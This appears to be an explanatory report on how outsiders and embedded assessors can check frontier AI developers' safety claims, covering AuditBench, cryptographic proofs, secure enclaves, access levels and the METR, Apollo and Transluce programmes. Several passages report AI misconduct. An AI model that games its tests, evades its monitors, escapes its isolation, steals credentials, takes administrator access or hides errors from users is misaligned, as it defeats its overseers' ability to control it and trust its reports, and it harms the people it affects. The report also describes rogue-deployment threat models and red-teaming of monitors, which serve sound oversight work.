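| A system can pass tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way | The reasoning does not matter if the system consistently passes a good set of tests |
| Explanations are often unreliable | Explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense, so auditors should test for harm |
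| The results give little help in fixing faults | Fixing faults is a different job, and combining the two creates a conflict of interest |

AuditBench supports the first objection. With ordinary chat, the investigator failed in nearly two thirds of its attempts, often because it never found the situation that triggered the behaviour. AuditBench also cites a study by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

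AuditBench gives less support to Casper and colleagues' wider claim that white-box access lets auditors find more, since the best tools worked through prompts. But an auditor who holds the weights can use all of those prompting methods, including the ones a closed interface may not offer. The results show only that current tools for reading activations added little for this investigator, so access to the weights may still be useful. AuditBench also did not test access to the training data, where a few of the 40,000 documents would have revealed the behaviour.

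O'Neil's approach would work well for flattery and self-promotion, which the investigator reliably found through ordinary chat. With records of real conversations, O'Neil might also catch the favouritism toward Anthropic, if she thought to compare users by employer. Such records also show how the model behaves when it is not being tested. But O'Neil gets her records from companies, or from regulators who can demand them. A researcher studying a closed chatbot from outside does not have these records, which Casper and colleagues would class as outside-the-box information.

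AuditBench cannot settle whether auditors should also explain and repair faults, because that is a disagreement about what audits are for. O'Neil's reply about passing tests consistently is reasonable for a formula that ranks patients, which gives the same patient the same score whether or not anyone is checking. But a language model may detect that it is being tested, and then even a long record of passed tests may not show how it behaves with real users.

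## Ask for evidence that queries cannot give

An outsider needs evidence from the developer to test claims about training data or internal use, and is more likely to get it by asking for only what the test requires. A developer that would never share its weights might still return token probabilities or let someone read a sample of logs.

| Claim that queries leave open | Least intrusive evidence | What it would show |
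|---|---|---|
| The endpoint serves the same model that the developer tested | Token probabilities, with the developer's own readings from the time of the test | Even a small change, though new hardware can look the same |
| Without production safeguards, Astra turns 42.4% of the flaws in ExploitGym into working attacks | An unfiltered model, reached through an ordinary interface | The score with the safeguards off |
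| The developer did not train the model on a benchmark | Training records | Whether the questions are in the training data |
| Mythos 5.1 worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs | Logs of internal use | Whether the count is right, and how much use the monitoring covers |
| Engineers investigate every alarm from the company's monitoring | Staff interviews, checked against the logs | What people do when nobody writes it down |
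| The model does not tailor its answers to the user's politics | The weights, or a tool that runs tests on them | Whether the activations contain a usable trace of the user's politics |

She can often narrow a request further. To check for contamination, an assessor (an outside body with non-public access under an agreement) could watch the developer search its training data for 500 test questions, then report the number of matches without reading the rest of the data. A search for exact wording would miss paraphrases, so the assessor should also choose some of the search terms.

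Training records also help in checking safety claims. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* cites John Steidley of Palisade Research, who says that only training records can show whether a developer trained its model to do well on a test of whether it resists shutdown. A model trained for the test might pass it and still resist shutdown in other situations.

Even a modest request, such as one for token probabilities, carries a risk for the developer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outsiders can use these probabilities to work out details of a model's design, such as its size. Developers usually reserve more sensitive access for assessors. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, OpenAI let it query a "railfree" version and read the model's raw chain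 of thought.

### Prove a score without revealing the weights

A developer can also prove some claims while keeping its weights secret. It first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a short string calculated from the weights and a secret random number. Changing a single weight would change the string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the weights. The developer can then give a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For a benchmark score, the procedure would be:

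1. The developer puts the commitment in the system card.
2. The researcher then writes 500 new questions. The developer cannot have trained the committed model on them, because they did not exist when it fixed the weights.
3. The developer runs the model and returns the answers, with a proof that it knows weights which match the commitment and produce these answers.
4. The researcher checks the proof on an ordinary computer and grades the answers herself.

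She also has to fix the random numbers the model uses to choose its words, for example by supplying them herself. Otherwise the developer could run the test 20 times and submit a proof of only the best run.

She may not have to repeat the whole calculation, which would require the weights, to check the answers. Running a language model consists largely of multiplying tables of numbers (matrices), and in the 1970s the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described a way to check a multiplication that takes much less computation than repeating it. Suppose the developer multiplies [1 2; 3 4] by [2 0; 1 3], where a semicolon separates the rows, and claims that the product is [4 6; 10 13], although the last number should be 12.

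The researcher picks two random numbers, say 1 and 1. She multiplies the second matrix by them, which gives (2, 4), and multiplies the first matrix by that, which gives (10, 22). The claimed product times (1, 1) gives (10, 23), so the claim is false. If she had picked 1 and 0, both calculations would have given (4, 10) and she would have missed the error. But if she draws each number from a million possibilities, she would miss the error only if the second number is zero, which has a one in a million chance. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the check takes about 300 million multiplications instead of a trillion.

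In this simple version, she sees both matrices. A zero-knowledge proof combines random checks like this with cryptography that hides the weights and forces the developer to use the ones it committed to.

Producing the proof is the slow part. In 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 500 answers would take 125 hours, or about five days. The leading closed models are probably much larger, and they may write thousands of words of reasoning before each answer. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues still thought these tools would probably have to handle large computations more efficiently before anyone could rely on them at scale.

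Spot checks would take less computation than proving every answer, and could help confirm which model is answering. Suppose a provider sends a tenth of requests to a substitute model. The researcher collects her answers first, then picks 50 at random and asks for proofs. The chance that all 50 came from the committed model is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the provider would almost certainly fail to prove at least one. In practice, even an honest provider's answer could differ slightly from the one it can prove, because proof systems work with whole numbers and graphics processors with rounded decimals.

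### Run the test inside sealed hardware

A zero-knowledge proof of this kind hides the weights from the researcher, but she still has to show the developer her questions, which she may want to keep secret too. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) considers using cryptography and hardware to protect both sides.

The hardware solution uses a secure enclave, a part of a computer that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The chip's manufacturer gives each chip a secret key. When the enclave starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the enclave's software and signs it with the key, a process called attestation. The developer and the researcher each check the signature and confirm that the fingerprint matches a test program they have both read. The developer then sends the enclave the model's encrypted weights, the researcher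 sends her encrypted questions, and the enclave releases only the score.

This is far faster than a zero-knowledge proof, because the chip runs the model normally. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (2024) found that the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 chip slowed most language-model queries by less than 10%. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 40 billion weights at the common 16-bit precision. A larger model has to run on several chips, whose connections also need protection. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at once.

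The two methods also require trust in different parties:

| Evidence for a score | Who or what the reader has to trust |
|---|---|
| The developer's statement | The developer |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics, and the software that checks the proof |
| Attested hardware | The chip's manufacturer, the test program, and the chip's resistance to tampering by whoever has it in their building |

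The developer or its cloud provider will usually own the machine, so the party with the best opportunity to attack the chip may be the one whose claim is being tested.

Neither method can show that the test was a good one. A developer could prove that its model scored 80% on SWE-bench Pro, even though about 30% of the tasks are broken. It could also prove that the model passed every safety test, but the model might have recognised them as tests. A proof also covers only the model the developer committed to, which may not be the one its staff use.

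### Levels of access and levels of assurance

Many claims can't be checked by proving a single computation. For example, to find out whether engineers follow up on alarms, somebody has to read the records and talk to the engineers. Companies allow only assessors to do this, so an ordinary outsider needs to know how much an assessor was able to see. Two proposals from January 2026 offer terms for describing that access.

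Charnock and colleagues describe what an assessor of dangerous capabilities receives:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

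They believe the levels correspond to three standards in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Even AL1, their black-box level, can give an assessor more than the public gets, because it may include a model with its refusals and filters removed.

Assessors also need time to design new tests and repair faulty ones. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The longest assessments in their scheme take more than 20 working days.

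*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence an audit justifies. At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of one system. This is the best that current practice achieves, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all frontier developers. At AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. Auditors at AAL-3 would take still less for granted, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues do not think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet.

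More access does not always bring more assurance. An assessor with a model's weights may still not know whether staff use a different model. Brundage and colleagues also want each audit to state the conditions under which its findings hold, and to expire when those conditions change. Brundage's co-authors include employees of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work if auditing became standard.

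### What METR learned inside the companies

The most informative assessments so far concern models that outsiders cannot query. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without any human knowing or permitting it.

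METR asked whether the agents had the means to take harmful actions, a motive to attempt them, and the opportunity to succeed despite the safeguards. A researcher with an ordinary account can learn something about means by testing public models, but very little about opportunity, which depends on how each company monitors its own agents. METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly could have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. This judgement about what was possible rests partly on public evidence such as system cards.

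METR did not need the companies' approval to publish the report, although it had needed approval for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. But each company could approve or withhold its own non-public information, and until then it could leave the project without METR telling anyone. METR admits that its need for good working relationships affected some decisions, such as which redactions to contest. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor important to the conclusions.

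The right to leave silently can make an industry look safer than it is. Suppose ten companies join such a project and three have a serious problem. If two of those three withdraw, the report might be accurate about the remaining eight, but readers will see a problem at one company in eight instead of three in ten.

Assessors have also tested the monitoring itself. METR (2026) reports that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In a separate three-week exercise at OpenAI, another METR employee and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research did the same and also found new vulnerabilities. Outsiders could not find these weaknesses by querying a chatbot, because their queries never pass through the systems that monitor the companies' own agents.

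The investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how much an assessor can learn after something goes wrong. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 took part in the attack, stealing Hugging Face's internal credentials and copying private code. Agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's systems. METR concluded in its August 2026 report that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the agents' test was scored, not to steal the answers. Hugging Face could see the intrusion, but the agents' messages and reasoning were in OpenAI's records.

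Mother Jones reports that the investigators, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit, had only six days at OpenAI, two at first and four more after two further invitations. If all three had read for eight hours a day, they would have had about seven seconds for each of the 70,000 messages and files. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that these analyses often contained errors or left out key details. The broad findings are therefore easier to rely on than any detailed account of why particular agents acted as they did.

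Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem in this incident, which arose much earlier in development. Evidence from another model supports this. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, while still in training, began leaving notes for later versions of itself with instructions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. A researcher who queried only the released model would not have seen those notes.

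### Assessors inside OpenAI and Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the evaluators would have "employee-like access". Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that month, a voluntary agreement that includes outside assessment.

Anthropic's programme came first. The company's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the programme has three tiers, and METR is the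 only evaluator in the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards), including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. It has also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again.
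- Apollo Research will examine whether training rewards models for subverting controls, whether tests or internal use reveal such behaviour, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will judge how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviours such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, a company that studies models' internals, will analyse models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them.

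The terms differ considerably between assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe three of the arrangements:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People and time** | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks, from early December |
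| **Material** | Tools and systems broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Code, data and training records for agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, selected internal tests, many transcripts |
| **Employees** | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI has authorized | Staff whom OpenAI has authorized |
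| **Publication** | No prior approval; Anthropic can remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data | OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request the removal of non-public information; no results on models it uses only internally |

Critics say OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's promise, and Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the four assessors have narrow scopes, that none can read Slack, where employees talk to each other, and that only two seem to be allowed to speak to employees. Tomek Korbak, who served as technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators before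 OpenAI fired him, called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to take back quietly.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but agrees that it does not meet the September commitment. The reply explains why OpenAI might begin cautiously, but not why Anthropic could offer METR much broader access a month earlier.

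Doubts about the scope have continued. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If that remains the scope, Apollo could still find that this part of the training rewarded subversion, but it could not rule this out for OpenAI's training in general. It would also have almost no evidence about how models behave in internal use.

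Companies have reasons to limit access. An assessor who works with several developers could carry secrets between them or have those secrets stolen. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Such risks justify guarded laptops and background checks more easily than they justify limiting an assessor to a list of employees.

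### What a reader can check in an assessor's report

The reader of an assessor's report cannot see the logs or interview the engineers, so she has to trust the assessor instead of the developer. She can check some things that bear on whether the assessor deserves that trust, including its financial ties to the developer. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

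She can also check the terms of access, if the assessor publishes them. Transluce has promised to list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and to describe its conditions using AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. If the report covers a released model, she can test some of its findings herself. For example, if Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests miss a form of flattery, she can write new prompts that invite it and count how often the public model responds that way.

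The assessor still depends on the developer, even where the report might seem to be sufficient evidence on its own. She usually sees the records the developer supplies and cannot tell whether they are complete. Commitments could also help here. If the developer published a short fingerprint of each day's logs at the time, an assessor could detect later changes to them, although the developer could still have failed to log something.

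Staff interviews raise a similar problem. Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the fact some other way. When a report relies on OpenAI's confirmation, the reader again has to trust OpenAI. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so, and readers can treat the refusal as evidence.

An assessor's right to publish can matter as much as its access. Suppose one model in five has a serious problem, and an assessor finds 80% of such problems without raising false alarms. If the assessor publishes everything it finds, a clean report lowers the probability of a problem from 20% to about 5%. If the developer can keep half of the findings out of the report, the reader learns of only 40% of the problems, and a clean report lowers the probability only to 13%. The two reports could be identical, so the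 assessor needs to state whether redactions changed its conclusions. METR can do this at Anthropic, and Apollo and Transluce can do it at OpenAI. Transluce's findings on models that OpenAI uses only internally will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, not to the public.
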